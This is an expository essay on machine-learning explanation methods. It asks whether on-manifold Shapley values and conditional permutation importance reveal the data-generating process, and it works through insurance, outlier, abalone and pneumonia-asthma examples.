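# Whether explanations that stay on the data manifold can reveal how the data were produced

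## Model explanations, the data manifold and the question

An on-manifold explanation explains a machine-learning model's prediction using only realistic inputs. Many methods explain a trained model by altering its inputs and recording how the output changes. Some of the altered inputs describe things that cannot exist, such as a 20-year-old with 21 years of driving experience. An explanation that includes the model's output on such inputs is called off-manifold. The name comes from the data manifold, the region in the space of all conceivable inputs where real data occur.

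Some researchers who favour on-manifold explanations also claim that these explanations describe the data as well as the model, and through the data, the process that produced it. If so, a biologist with a good model could learn some biology from its explanations. Critics object that a pattern in data need not reflect a cause, and that a model's output on unrealistic inputs is as much a fact about the model as its output on realistic ones.

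### Supervised models and explanation by perturbation

A supervised model is a function $f$ that takes a list of features $X = (X_1, \dots, X_n)$ and returns a prediction of a target $Y$. A learning algorithm chooses the function using records that contain both the features and the target, favouring functions with a low average error. In *Scientific Inference With Interpretable Machine Learning*, Freiesleben, Molnar and colleagues (2022) use the school grades of Portuguese students as their example. A straight line fitted to one feature, the grade in Portuguese, predicts a mathematics grade of 10.46 out of 20 for a student with an average Portuguese grade, and adds 0.77 for each further point. Both numbers are easy to interpret. A neural network that uses all the recorded features cuts the mean squared error on unseen students from 16.0 to 8.9, but its weights can't be interpreted in the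 same way, because a high weight may raise, lower or not change the predicted grade, depending on all the other weights.

Perturbation gets around this by using only the model's inputs and output. An analyst changes the Portuguese grade, runs the model again, and sees how the prediction changes. The result is usually a feature attribution, a score for each feature that measures how much it contributed. *Explaining by Removing* (Covert, Lundberg and Lee, 2020) showed that 26 published methods, including the popular SHAP and LIME, all work by simulating the removal of features. The methods differ in how they remove a feature, which behaviour of the model they track, and how they summarise the results as scores.

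Removing a feature is difficult because a model built for thirty features will not run on twenty-nine. Some methods replace the feature with zero or blur it. Others train a separate model for every subset of features, which takes a lot of computation. Many, including SHAP, replace the feature with values from the data and average the model's output over many such replacements. Whether the resulting inputs are realistic depends on where those values come from.

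### The Shapley formula and its two value functions

The dispute over realistic inputs has centred on Shapley values. Lloyd Shapley published the formula in 1953 as a way to divide a team's earnings among its members. Applied to a model, the features are the team and the prediction is what they earn. Write $N$ for the set of all $n$ features, $S$ for a subset of them (a coalition), and $v(S)$ for the model's output when only the features in $S$ are known. The score of feature $i$ is

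$$\phi_i = \sum_{S \subseteq N \setminus \{i\}} \frac{|S|!\,(n-|S|-1)!}{n!}\,\bigl[v(S \cup \{i\}) - v(S)\bigr].$$

The term in brackets is the change in output from adding feature $i$ to a coalition $S$ that lacks it. The fraction in front is the share of all orderings of the features in which exactly the members of $S$ come before $i$. So the score is the average change in output from adding $i$, taken over all orderings. The scores of all features add up to the difference between this prediction and the model's average prediction.

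The formula is silent on how to compute $v(S)$. The rule that does so is the value function, and two are in common use. The conditional value function is the mean of the model's output over cases that share the known values:

$$v_{\text{cond}}(S) = \mathbb{E}[f(X) \mid X_S = x_S].$$

The marginal value function keeps the known values and takes the rest from records drawn at random, whether or not they fit:

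$$v_{\text{marg}}(S) = \mathbb{E}[f(x_S, X_{\bar S})],$$

where $\bar S$ stands for the features outside $S$, drawn without regard to $x_S$.

In a toy example, an insurer has four customers, aged 20, 30, 40 and 50. All of them began driving at 18, so they have 2, 12, 22 and 32 years of experience. The insurer's model sets the yearly premium at 2,000 − 10 × age − 20 × experience. The youngest customer pays 1,760, which is 450 more than the average of 1,310. The task is to divide this difference between age and experience.

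| Known features | Marginal value | Conditional value |
|---|---|---|
| none | 1,310 | 1,310 |
| age 20 | 1,460 | 1,760 |
| experience 2 | 1,610 | 1,760 |
| both | 1,760 | 1,760 |

The marginal value of 1,460 is the average of the model's premiums for a 20-year-old with 2, 12, 22 and 32 years of experience. Three of these drivers would have started driving at age 8, two years before birth and twelve years before birth. The conditional value uses only customers aged 20, and there is just one. With two features, each arrival order has weight one half, so the marginal Shapley value of age is ½(1,460 − 1,310) + ½(1,760 − 1,610) = 150, and that of experience is 300. The conditional Shapley values are 225 each, and both pairs add up to 450.

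The marginal scores follow the formula inside the model. Chen, Janizek and colleagues (2020) note in *True to the Model or True to the Data?* that for any linear model, the marginal score is the coefficient times the feature's value minus its mean, which here gives −10 × (20 − 35) = 150. The conditional scores are equal because each feature determines the other in these records, so knowing one means knowing both. In a real dataset, few or no records exactly match the known values, so researchers have to estimate the conditional distribution with another model.

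The terminology is inconsistent. Many papers call the conditional version observational and the marginal version interventional. *Rethinking XAI Evaluation* (2026) also lists a "joint-marginal" variant, which draws each missing feature separately from its own column and so breaks the links among the missing features too. Authors also disagree about which version is standard. *Computing Conditional Shapley Values Using Tabular Foundation Models* (2026) describes the conditional version as standard, whereas Gnasso (2026), in *Semiparametric Inference for Conditional Shapley Feature Importance*, points out that recent releases of widely used software default to the marginal one. Some of the confusion goes back to the 2017 paper that made SHAP popular, which, according to Chen and colleagues, defined the conditional version but used the marginal one in practice as an approximation.

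### Three definitions of the data manifold

Images are the easiest example of data that fill only part of the available space. An image with randomly coloured pixels is almost always noise, and pictures of faces occupy a tiny part of the space of possible pictures, as *Mathematical Foundations of Geometric Deep Learning* (2025) explains. Combining pixels from different images can easily produce one outside the part that real images occupy. In *Shapley Explainability on the Data Manifold*, Frye, de Mijolla and colleagues (2020) kept some pixels of a handwritten digit and filled in the others from the rest of the dataset, as the marginal value function requires. The resulting images don't look like anything a person would write.

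The manifold hypothesis holds that high-dimensional data often lie near a surface of far fewer dimensions. In mathematics, a manifold is a curve or smooth surface, or the equivalent in more dimensions. *The Data Manifold under the Microscope* (2026) stays close to that meaning, modelling a dataset as a union of smooth surfaces, possibly with edges. Machine-learning papers often use the word more loosely, and it may mean little more than "where the data are". At least three definitions are in use. Faculty's *Why you should care about on-manifold explanations* (2020) introduces the subject with two features, age and driving experience, which can also be used to compare these definitions.

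Frye and colleagues define the manifold by constraints. They suppose that $d$ unobserved (latent) variables $z_1, \dots, z_d$ produce the $n$ features,

$$x_i = g_i(z_1, \dots, z_d;\, \epsilon_i),$$

where $\epsilon_i$ is noise. When the noise is small, a data point can move in only $d$ directions and still look like data, so the features obey $n - d$ equations $\Psi_k(x_1, \dots, x_n) = 0$. If everyone starts to drive at 18, a single latent variable, the time since a person's eighteenth birthday, fixes both age and experience. Two features less one latent variable leaves one equation, age − experience − 18 = 0, and the manifold is a line.

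People start driving at different ages. If we treat this variation as noise, the equation holds only roughly and the line becomes a band. If we instead make the starting age a second latent variable, $d$ equals $n$ and no equations remain, so counting constraints excludes nothing, not even a 20-year-old with 21 years of driving experience. That nobody has driven for longer than they have lived is an inequality. It gives the region an edge without lowering its dimension, so a definition built on equations does not include it.

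Probability density offers another route. Taufiq, Blöbaum and Minorics (2023), in *Manifold Restricted Interventional Shapley Values*, define the density manifold as

$$\mathcal{D}_\epsilon = \{x : p(x) > \epsilon\},$$

all points where the joint density $p$ of the features exceeds a threshold $\epsilon$. Suppose that drivers' ages are spread evenly from 20 to 80 and that starting ages follow a bell curve around 18 with a standard deviation of one year. A threshold of 0.001 then admits drivers who started between about 16 and 20. The number 0.001 means little by itself, because a density has units: record experience in months and the same region needs a threshold of about 0.00008.

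Fixing a share of the probability, $\alpha$, and taking the smallest region that holds it is often more natural. Taufiq and colleagues call this region the mass manifold and build it by finding the highest density threshold at which the region still holds $\alpha$. Statisticians call it a highest density region. *Nonparametric estimation of directional highest density regions* (2020) states that it has the smallest possible volume for its probability and that every point inside is at least as dense as every point outside. Among the drivers above, the 95% region is the same as the region produced by the threshold of 0.001. The 99.9% region, which uses a share that Taufiq and colleagues use in a simulation, extends to starting ages between 14.7 and 21.3. Changing the units from years to months does not change either region.

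| Driver | Age at start | On the line | Density above 0.001 | Smallest region with 99.9% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| age 20, experience 2 | 18 | yes | yes | yes |
| age 40, experience 19 | 21 | no | no | yes |
| age 45, experience 5 | 40 | no | no | no |
| age 20, experience 12 | 8 | no | no | no |
| age 20, experience 21 | −1 | no | no | no |

Every column leaves out both the driver who started before birth and the 45-year-old who learned at 40, though the latter is an ordinary person. "Off the manifold" therefore covers rare cases as well as impossible ones, and how many rare cases it covers depends on a threshold that somebody chose. A bell curve never reaches zero, so with a low enough threshold, even a driver who started before birth would count as on the manifold.

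The boundary is firmer where a rule makes a combination impossible. In the French motor insurance data that *Conditional expectation network for SHAP* (2023) analyses, the bonus-malus scale sets premiums by claims history. Drivers need at least ten accident-free years to reach its lowest level, so no 20-year-old can be at that level. *Causal Analysis of Shapley Values* (2024) gives the simpler example of someone under 16 holding a driving licence.

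### Observing and intervening

The data manifold comes from observed data. Claims about how data arise usually also concern what would happen if someone intervened to change a variable. The standard tool for distinguishing observation from intervention is the structural causal model, a set of equations that define how each variable depends on its direct causes.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Models* (2018) uses a gas grill to illustrate the difference between observing a variable and setting it. The gas level equals the knob setting if the gas is connected, the flame equals the gas level if someone presses the igniter, and meat on the grill cooks according to the flame. With the knob at 3, the flame is at 3 and the meat comes out well done. If somebody instead sees the flame at 1, the equations imply that the gas level and the knob are also at 1, so observing a variable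 gives information about its causes. Now suppose that the knob stays at 3 but somebody forces the flame down to 1 by other means. To represent this intervention, one replaces the equation for the flame with "flame = 1" and leaves the other equations alone. The meat comes out rare, but the gas level is still 3, because setting a variable changes only its effects.

In Judea Pearl's notation, $\mathbb{E}[Y \mid X = x]$ is the mean of $Y$ among cases where $X$ happens to equal $x$, and $\mathbb{E}[Y \mid do(X = x)]$ is the mean of $Y$ if someone sets $X$ to $x$ for everybody. The two can come apart when $X$ and $Y$ share a cause that nobody has accounted for, as *Incorporating structural uncertainty in causal decision making* (2025) explains, since cases with $X = x$ then differ from the rest in ways that also affect $Y$. Taufiq and colleagues use a model small enough to work through by hand:

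$$X_1 = \epsilon_1, \qquad X_2 = 0.85\,X_1 + \sqrt{1 - 0.85^2}\;\epsilon_2, \qquad Y = X_1,$$

with $\epsilon_1$ and $\epsilon_2$ independent draws from a standard normal distribution. Here $X_1$ causes both $X_2$ and $Y$, and $X_2$ has no effect on $Y$. Among cases where $X_2$ happens to be 2, the mean of $Y$ is 0.85 × 2 = 1.7, because a high $X_2$ usually comes with a high $X_1$. If someone sets $X_2$ to 2, the equation for $Y$ stays as it was and the mean of $Y$ is 0.

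Supervised learning estimates observational quantities. The function with the lowest expected squared error is $\mathbb{E}[Y \mid X = x]$. *Towards Causal Representation Learning* (2021) shows the resulting limitation in a table of model types. A statistical model can be learned from data alone, but it predicts only for new cases that arise in the same way as the old ones. A structural causal model can also be used to predict the results of interventions and what would have happened otherwise, but the table has a question mark for whether it can be learned from data.

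The term "interventional", often used for marginal Shapley values, is misleading here. The name comes from work that, as Taufiq and colleagues describe it, separates a person's real features from the numbers that go into the model. Typing "12" into the experience field of a 20-year-old's form intervenes on the model's input and leaves the other fields unchanged. This shows what the model would predict, but not how twelve more years of driving would affect the driver's accident rate.

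### The question and why the answer matters

The data-generating process, or data-generating mechanism, is the real-world process that produced the features and the target in a model's training records. For the insurer, it includes driving lessons, licensing law, traffic, and the accidents that customers choose to report. It does not include the arithmetic by which the model turns an age into a premium. The distinction can be confusing because "mechanism" is used for both the model's workings and the process that produced the data. Chen and colleagues, for example, apply the word to a bank's lending model and also to a process in nature.

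The question is whether keeping an explanation on the data manifold makes it informative about how the data were produced and, if so, whether it shows only which features and outcomes are associated or also which of them cause the others. Gnasso (September 2026) treats the choice between conditional and marginal Shapley values as unsettled and holds that they measure different things. That would explain why the dispute has lasted, and it makes it important to know which measure a given reader needs.

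Freiesleben and colleagues distinguish two such readers. One is the scientist, who has checked a model and now trusts it enough to learn from it. In an example from Chen and colleagues, cancer researchers want to know which genes' activity determines how a patient's leukaemia responds to a drug, and they use a model's feature scores to choose genes for further tests. They have no interest in the model itself. If on-manifold scores reveal causes, the highest-scoring genes are drug targets, but if the scores reveal only associations, those genes are just candidates for further testing, and switching some of them off in a laboratory will have no effect.

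The auditor is suspicious of the model itself and wants to know whether it has bugs, whether it breaks the law, and what it would do with a strange application. Freiesleben and colleagues point out that auditors care even about a model's behaviour on unrealistic combinations of features, which a scientist can ignore. An auditor who asks whether a bank's model uses an applicant's age needs a score that describes the model, because a score that describes the bank's customers could lead the auditor to blame the model for a pattern in the population.

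## What goes wrong when a model is evaluated off the manifold

A learning algorithm can check a model against reality only at the records it has. Two functions that agree on every record have the same training error, however far apart they are elsewhere, and the data give no reason to prefer either. The insurer's four customers show how large the gap can be. All of them began driving at 18, so age − experience − 18 is zero for each, and adding a multiple of it to the premium changes nobody's bill. Adding 30 times that quantity turns the old formula, 2,000 − 10 × age − 20 × experience, into

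$$1{,}460 + 20 \times \text{age} - 50 \times \text{experience}.$$

Under both formulas, the youngest customer pays 1,760 and the oldest pays 860. But a 20-year-old with 32 years of experience would pay 1,160 under the old formula and 260 under the new one. The youngest customer's marginal Shapley values, which average over impossible combinations like this one, change from 150 for age and 300 for experience to −300 for age and 750 for experience. The conditional values stay at 225 each. Data from a million more customers would not show which formula is right if they had all started driving at 18.

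In regions with no training data, a model's output depends on the learning algorithm. A linear model continues in a straight line, a decision tree repeats the average of some group of training records, and neural networks that agree closely on the data can disagree with one another. An explanation that uses these outputs relies on extrapolation, so it partly describes the algorithm's default behavior.

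### Shuffling one column

Leo Breiman introduced permutation importance in 2001. An analyst shuffles one column of the data, leaves the others alone, and measures how much the model's error grows:

$$\text{PI}_j = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\Bigl[L\bigl(y_i, f(x_i^{\pi,j})\bigr) - L\bigl(y_i, f(x_i)\bigr)\Bigr],$$

where $L$ is the loss and $x_i^{\pi,j}$ is record $i$ with its value of feature $j$ taken from another record. A partial dependence plot works in a similar way. It sets a feature to the same value in every record, averages the predictions, and repeats this over a range of values. Individual conditional expectation (ICE) plots draw the curve for each record separately.

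*Unrestricted Permutation forces Extrapolation* (Hooker, Mentch and Zhou, 2019) advises against "permute-and-predict" methods when features depend on one another. These methods take little compute and work with any trained model, but shuffling a feature breaks its links to the others. If a dataset records both sex and pregnancy, shuffling the pregnancy column marks men as pregnant at about the same rate as women. *Machine Learning for Event Reconstruction in Imaging Atmospheric Cherenkov Telescopes* (2026) gives an example from gamma-ray astronomy, where one feature is the logarithm of an image's brightness divided by the product of its width and length. Shuffling that feature, or the brightness, width or length, produces records in which the logarithm doesn't match the other three values.

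Whether anyone should want the importance of a correlated feature with the others held fixed depends on the application, and Hooker and colleagues accept that. Their main complaint is about estimation. Even someone who wants the permutation importance of the true relationship will get a wrong number from a flexible model. To show this, they generated a target from ten features, each spread evenly between 0 and 1:

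$$Y = X_1 + X_2 + X_3 + X_4 + X_5 + 0X_6 + 0.5X_7 + 0.8X_8 + 1.2X_9 + 1.5X_{10} + \epsilon.$$

In a linear relationship, shuffling feature $j$ adds $2\beta_j^2\,\text{Var}(X_j)$ to the mean squared error, where $\beta_j$ is its coefficient. The formula doesn't include correlations between features, so the coefficients determine the true ranking. Hooker and colleagues fitted linear regressions, small neural networks and random forests (averages of many decision trees) to datasets of 2,000 records each. With independent features, all three recovered the ranking. When $X_1$ and $X_2$ had a correlation of 0.9, the linear regressions still recovered it, but the forests and networks ranked $X_1$ and $X_2$ above $X_3$, $X_4$ and $X_5$, which have the same coefficient, and often above $X_9$, which has a larger one.

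In a variant where $X_1$ and $X_2$ had coefficients of 0.8, their average rank should have been 4, where 1 is the least important feature. Larger samples removed the bias when correlations were weak, but when correlations were strong the rank improved without ever falling below 5, even with 5,000 records.

In a two-feature example, the target is $X_1$ plus a little noise and $X_2$ is irrelevant, but the features have a correlation of 0.9, so the 200 training points lie along the diagonal of a square. Shuffling $X_2$ scatters them over the whole square, including two corners with no training data. A decision tree cuts the square into rectangles and predicts the average target of the training points in each. For a point with $X_1 = 0.1$ and a shuffled $X_2$ of 0.9, the right prediction is 0.1. But the rectangle containing this point must extend far enough to include training data, and in some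 trees it includes points where both features are high and the target is near 0.9. The forest averages over its trees, so its prediction is too high and $X_2$ appears to matter. Neural networks fail differently. Hooker and colleagues trained 100 of them on similar data and found that their predictions varied much more away from the diagonal, which also inflates the apparent importance.

Plots have the same problem. The ICE curves for these models follow the true relationship reasonably well where there are data but can depart from it elsewhere. One can cut off the unsupported part of each curve, but averaging the rest creates a new error. At high values of $X_1$, only records with high $X_2$ would remain, so the plot would show any effect of $X_2$ as an effect of $X_1$.

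These errors can affect which features a researcher keeps. In a random forest trained on hourly bicycle rentals with 14 features, temperature ranked high by standard permutation importance. When Hooker and colleagues shuffled temperature and then trained a new forest, temperature ranked quite low. A researcher selecting features by the first ranking might have kept temperature and dropped the year. The season and other features carry much of the same information as temperature, so temperature could rank low even if cyclists respond to the weather.

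### Why a sound measure needs another model

The subtitle of Hooker and colleagues' paper states that variable importance "requires at least one more model". They compare four alternatives:

- Draw new values of the feature from its distribution given the other features, which requires a model of that distribution.
- Drop the feature and train a new model without it.
- Shuffle the feature and train a new model on the shuffled data.
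- Draw new values conditionally and also train a new model.

For squared error and an optimal predictor, all four measure the same thing up to a factor of two:

$$\mathbb{E}\Bigl[\bigl(f(X) - \mathbb{E}[f(X) \mid X_{-j}]\bigr)^2\Bigr],$$

where $X_{-j}$ stands for all features except $j$. This is the part of the prediction that the other features cannot reproduce. In the ten-feature simulation, the four measures agreed on the ranking for forests, networks and linear regressions alike.

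Retraining alone is not always enough. Hooker and colleagues added pure noise features, each correlated with one of the ten real features, and tested whether they improved prediction. A valid test at the 5% level should find an improvement about 5% of the time. When the comparison model used shuffled copies of the noise features, the rate was often far higher, especially when there were many noise features. It stayed near 5% when the copies were drawn from the true conditional distribution. They therefore regard the fourth alternative, which combines conditioning with retraining, as the best.

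The extra model also changes what "importance" means. Under conditional shuffling, two strongly correlated features both score low because each can substitute for the other. *Measuring Variable Importance via Accumulated Local Effects* (2025) describes this as a substantial underestimate. For someone who wants to recover the coefficients, ordinary shuffling therefore scores correlated features too high and conditional shuffling scores them too low, though only ordinary shuffling takes the model far from its data. *TRIP* (2025) offers a statistical test for whether extrapolation has inflated a permutation score. In its simulations, correlated features scored much higher under ordinary than under conditional shuffling, while independent features scored about the same under both.

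Borgonovo, Cappelli and colleagues (2026), in *Trustworthy Feature Importance Avoids Unrestricted Permutations*, argue that some existing conditional methods still produce points outside the data. One such method predicts a feature from the others, shuffles the prediction errors among the records, and adds them back to the predictions. A large error added to a prediction near the top of the feature's range can produce a value outside that range. Their first proposal avoids this by converting each feature to a normal scale according to its rank, shuffling the errors on that scale, and converting back, so no value leaves its observed range. They prove that the new records have the same distribution as the real ones if the features have a Gaussian copula, meaning they are jointly normal after this rescaling.

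The second proposal applies the same conversion to knockoffs, artificial copies of the features that imitate the correlations among them. The third moves a feature only between the ends of a narrow interval around its current value, which keeps every new point close to a real one.

On Hooker and colleagues' ten-feature problem, the true conditional importance of $X_1$ falls from 0.167 without correlation to 0.033 with a correlation of 0.9. The first two proposals came close to these values for linear regressions and neural networks, but their results varied more for forests. This is a favourable test, because the features were simulated from a Gaussian copula. The third proposal did less well, as one of its two scores still ranked the features wrongly and the other treated $X_1$ and $X_2$ as though they were uncorrelated.

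The Boston housing data, which contain 506 records with 13 features and house values in thousands of dollars, show how badly a model can extrapolate. Borgonovo and colleagues fitted a linear regression with a product term for each pair of features, which explained about 92% of the variance in held-out data. Shuffling the share of land zoned for large plots raised the squared error by about 220. The variance of the house values is only 84, so with that column shuffled, the model did far worse than guessing the average every time. The feature's importance was 0.72 under the rank-based method but 54 under the knockoff method, so two methods with the same aim can disagree widely on real data.

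SHAP values for the same regression were just as strange. The model predicted a value of 6.0 for a house worth 8.8, yet the property tax rate received a score of 448. One of the predictions used to compute this score was −1,000.

A random forest fitted to the same data was much less affected. Its predictions are averages of observed house values, so they can't fall outside the range of those values, whereas product terms can grow very large for unusual combinations of features. Linear regressions did best in Hooker and colleagues' simulation, but the true relationship there was linear, so extrapolating into regions without data gave the right answer.

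### Importance without information

Better training does not remove the problem. In *A Guide to Feature Importance Methods for Scientific Inference* by Ewald, Bothmann and colleagues (2024), a counterexample uses a model whose predictions on the data are the best possible. $Y$ and $X_1$ are independent draws from a standard normal distribution, $X_2$ is an exact copy of $X_1$, and the model is

$$f(x) = x_1 - x_2.$$

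On real records the output is always 0. That is the mean of $Y$, and no function of these features can predict better, because neither contains any information about $Y$. The mean squared error is $\mathbb{E}[Y^2] = 1$. Now shuffle the first column and call the result $\tilde X_1$. It no longer equals $X_2$, and the error becomes

$$\mathbb{E}\bigl[(Y - \tilde X_1 + X_2)^2\bigr] = \text{Var}(Y) + \text{Var}(\tilde X_1) + \text{Var}(X_2) = 3.$$

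The permutation importance of $X_1$ is therefore 3 − 1 = 2, although $X_1$ is unrelated to the target. Shuffling $X_1$ conditional on $X_2$ changes nothing, because $X_2$ determines $X_1$, so the importance is 0.

A learning algorithm can produce such a model by accident. Ewald and colleagues simulated 10,000 records in which $Y = X_4 + X_5 + X_4X_5$ plus noise, so $X_1$ and its near-copy $X_2$ did not affect $Y$. A linear model with interaction terms, trained on 70% of the records, explained 99.7% of the variance in the rest. It also contained the term $0.36x_1 - 0.36x_2$, which is almost zero on every simulated record. By the arithmetic above, shuffling $X_1$ changes this term enough to add about 2 × 0.36² = 0.26 to the model's squared error of 0.01. Permutation importance therefore marked both features as relevant, but conditional importance did not.

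Ewald and colleagues prove that if a feature is independent of the other features given the target, a non-zero permutation importance implies that the feature is associated with the target. Real data seldom meet that condition. Whether or not the condition holds, a non-zero conditional importance implies that the feature is associated with the target given all the other features.

### Outliers, abalone and the correct answer

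Shapley values face the same difficulty, and Frye and colleagues tested how often it produces a wrong explanation. They generated eight datasets, each with 10,000 points and 20 features. For each point, a hidden variable $z$ is 0 or 1 with equal probability. In 99% of the points, every feature is a noisy reading of $z$. In the other 1%, the outliers, the first five features are noisy readings of the opposite value. Each dataset has a different noise level, with standard deviations from 0.01 to 0.15. They fitted each dataset with an isolation forest, which detects outliers by how few random cuts it takes to separate a point from the rest. Every forest classified the data with 100% accuracy.

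They then computed marginal and conditional Shapley values for the outliers, sampling directly from the known distributions so that errors in estimating the manifold could not affect the results. They counted an explanation as correct if the first five features had the five largest scores. About a quarter of the off-manifold explanations failed at the lowest noise level and two-thirds at the highest. The on-manifold error rate was far lower at every noise level. In one off-manifold explanation, the seventh feature, which behaves normally, scored higher than the second, fourth and fifth.

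The marginal value function causes this by creating new outliers. Suppose an outlier has $z = 1$ and only features 6 to 10 are known, all of them near 1. These five values are ordinary. The marginal value function takes the other fifteen from a random record. About half of all records have $z = 0$, and when one of these is drawn, the combined input has five features near 1 and fifteen near 0, which looks like an outlier to the forest. Features 6 to 10 then get some of the credit for an anomaly that the splicing produced. The conditional value function instead fills in values near 1, so the input stays ordinary.

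The first five features are "correct" because of how Frye and colleagues generated the data, not because of anything they found inside the forests. The experiment therefore assumes an answer to the question it seems to test. A forest with 100% accuracy separates the two classes on real points, but it could do so in many ways. The forests do give high outlier scores to spliced inputs, and the marginal values accurately reflect that behaviour, which might matter to an auditor or to an engineer who has to guarantee how the system handles strange inputs. The result is strong evidence that off-manifold values are unreliable for someone who wants to know what is unusual about a data point, but it does not show that they misdescribe the model.

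Frye and colleagues also examined global Shapley values, which average the scores for the correct class over the whole dataset. These values add up to the model's accuracy minus a baseline, where accuracy is the average probability the model gives to the correct class. Each feature's value is meant to be its share of that accuracy. In a toy dataset, one feature is the severity of a disease, another is the intensity of treatment, and the target is death. Severe cases get more treatment, so treatment is positively correlated with death, although it slightly lowers the risk at any given severity. The off-manifold value of treatment was negative, as if the model would be more accurate without it, because the calculation gives too much weight to rare combinations, such as a mild case that receives intensive treatment and ends in death. The on-manifold value was positive.

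The same thing happened with real measurements of abalone, a kind of sea snail. A neural network used eight features to predict, with 78% accuracy, whether an animal was older than the median age. Four weights and three lengths among the features are tightly correlated, so random splices often describe animals with impossible proportions. One feature received a large negative value off the manifold, while the on-manifold values stayed positive. Because the values must add up to a fixed total, a large negative one makes the others too high. Here the off-manifold values fail at their stated purpose, because a feature's share of the accuracy on real abalone should not depend on impossible ones.

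### Small steps off the manifold

Shuffling and splicing can move a record a long way. Methods that examine a model only close to real records, such as those based on gradients, should escape extrapolation, according to Hooker and colleagues. *The Failures of Marginal Influence-Based Attribution Methods for Global Time Series Explanations* (2026) shows that they can fail as well. Its example is a series in which the second value is always a fixed multiple of the first, $x_2 = \delta x_1$, and a model forecasts the third. Two of the models are

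$$f_1(x) = \beta x_2, \qquad f_3(x) = \beta x_2 + \gamma(x_2 - \delta x_1).$$

The term in brackets is zero on every possible series, so $f_1$ and $f_3$ make identical forecasts. But the gradient measures the effect of changing $x_1$ while $x_2$ stays fixed, and any such change moves the input off the line on which the data lie. This gradient is 0 for $f_1$ and $-\gamma\delta$ for $f_3$. As a check, a third model, $f_2(x) = \beta x_2 + \gamma x_1$, runs on series with added noise, where $x_1$ contains information that $x_2$ does not. The table gives the scores of $x_1$ under several methods.

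| Method | $f_1$ | $f_3$ (same as $f_1$ on the data) | $f_2$ ($x_1$ contributes) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Saliency (plain gradient) | 0.00 | 0.25 | 0.50 |
| SmoothGrad (gradient averaged over noisy copies) | 0.00 | 0.25 | 0.50 |
| Integrated Gradients (gradient summed along a path) | 0.00 | 0.20 | 0.40 |
| KernelSHAP | 0.00 | 0.20 | 0.42 |
| TimeSHAP (SHAP for sequences) | 0.00 | 0.11 | 0.22 |
| FIT and WinIT (realistic replacements) | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
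| Dynamask (smoothed replacements) | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.01 |

A developer can manipulate off-manifold explanations to conceal that a model relies on a particular feature, such as a person's sex.

*The Failures of Marginal Influence-Based Attribution Methods for Global Time Series Explanations* treats 0 as the correct score for both $f_1$ and $f_3$. Staying on the manifold requires only that the two scores be equal. The zero comes from a second rule, that an input should get no credit if the other inputs already determine the forecast. On the line, however, $x_1$ and $x_2$ determine each other, so this rule would give neither any credit. The methods that use more realistic replacements pass the test on $f_1$ and $f_3$, but FIT and WinIT also give 0 to the real contribution in $f_2$, and Dynamask barely detects it.

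## What an explanation can be about: the model, the data distribution or the causes

An importance score can be wrong about one thing and right about another, as the off-manifold scores were in Frye and colleagues' outlier experiment. Judging a score therefore requires knowing what it describes. The main candidates are the model, the data distribution and the causes that produced the data.

The fitted function $f$ gives an output for every possible input, including inputs that never occur. The joint distribution $P(X, Y)$ describes how often each combination of features and target occurs. The causal structure determines how the target would respond if someone changed a feature. Several causal structures can produce the same distribution, so knowing the distribution is not enough to identify the causes.

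### Asthma and pneumonia

In the mid-1990s, researchers trained models to predict which pneumonia patients would die, so that hospitals could admit high-risk patients and treat the rest as outpatients. Caruana, Lou and colleagues recount in *Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (2015) that one method that produced readable rules found a lower risk of death among patients with a history of asthma. The pattern was real, because doctors usually sent asthmatic patients straight to intensive care, and the treatment worked so well that they died less often than patients in general. Neural networks were the most accurate models, but the researchers chose logistic regression because they could not check the networks for other patterns of this kind.

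Caruana and colleagues later found the same pattern in records of 14,199 patients, using a model that adds up a separate curve for each feature and a few terms for pairs of features. "Asthma lowers the risk" is true of this model, because its asthma term reduces the predicted risk, and of the distribution, because asthmatic patients in the records died less often. But asthma does not make pneumonia less dangerous. Without hospital care, asthmatic patients have a much higher risk than others, so a hospital that used the model to send them home would withhold the treatment that had lowered their risk.

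Even the causal claim depends on which effect of asthma is meant. Asthma leads doctors to order intensive care, which prevents deaths, so asthma may really have lowered the death rate by that route. But someone deciding on admissions needs to know the effect of asthma without the extra care, which is to raise the death rate.

For 91% of patients, the recorded heart rate was 0, meaning that staff had not measured it or had assumed it was normal. The model predicts about the same risk at all rates from 40 to 120, but no patient had a recorded rate in that range, so the flat curve there describes only the model.

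A modeler can also make the model depart from the data on purpose. Caruana and colleagues point out that changing the asthma weight in the logistic regression from negative to positive would fix the problem. The edited model would fit the records less well but lead to better admission decisions.

Writers can easily slip from describing the distribution to making claims about the causes. *Significant association between asthma and a lower risk of mortality*, a meta-analysis of Covid-19 patients in Spain, found an odds ratio for death of 0.78 among people with asthma. Its next sentence states that asthma reduced the risk of death by 22%, which treats an association as an effect and an odds ratio as a risk ratio.

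### Faithful to what?

In *Conceptual challenges for interpretable machine learning*, Watson (2022) argues that researchers usually don't specify what an explanation should be faithful to, and that this "ambiguous fidelity" has caused confusing and unproductive debates.

In his example, a model diagnoses a patient called Jack with a rare disease. Jack has no outward symptoms and the treatment is dangerous, so he and his doctor, Dr. Jill, want to know why. The software company tells them only that the model is very accurate. Watson says this question could be asked at two levels. At the model level, Jack wants to know what about the algorithm, such as its training data or parameters, led to this output. At the system level, he wants to know what in his body accounts for the disease, assuming he has it.

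Causal questions are easy to answer at the model level if the model is fixed, gives the same output each time, and takes little compute to run. Dr. Jill can lower the heart rate in Jack's record, leave everything else alone, and run the model again. If the diagnosis disappears, heart rate was a cause of the model's diagnosis. This may mean very little at the system level, because heart rate could be a stand-in for an unmeasured process that causes the disease, or it could be so closely tied to another measurement that the altered record describes a biologically impossible patient. The answers at the two levels can differ even if the model's predictions are always right.

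Watson applies this to the dispute over marginal and conditional measures of variable importance (VI). Supporters of conditional measures hold that only theirs recover causal effects in the data-generating process, and supporters of marginal measures reply that only theirs recover causal effects in the model. Watson thinks the debate is "dissolved (rather than resolved)" once both sides see that they are asking different questions. If Jack suspects that the model misdiagnosed him because of his race, he needs a marginal measure. If Dr. Jill trusts the model and thinks it has found an unknown biomarker, then "conditional VI measures are needed in order to find the right causal structure".

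Read literally, that sentence makes conditional measures necessary but not sufficient, and Watson's procedure for the system level also includes building a structural causal model. Freiesleben and colleagues still correct him, because conditional methods reveal only associations unless one adds further assumptions. The problem is that his system level contains both the distribution and the causes. Chen and colleagues offer a similar pair of options, "true to the model" and "true to the data". The asthma pattern shows how the distribution and the causes can differ. A conditional score would correctly reflect the lower death rate, but a doctor who read it as biology would be misled.

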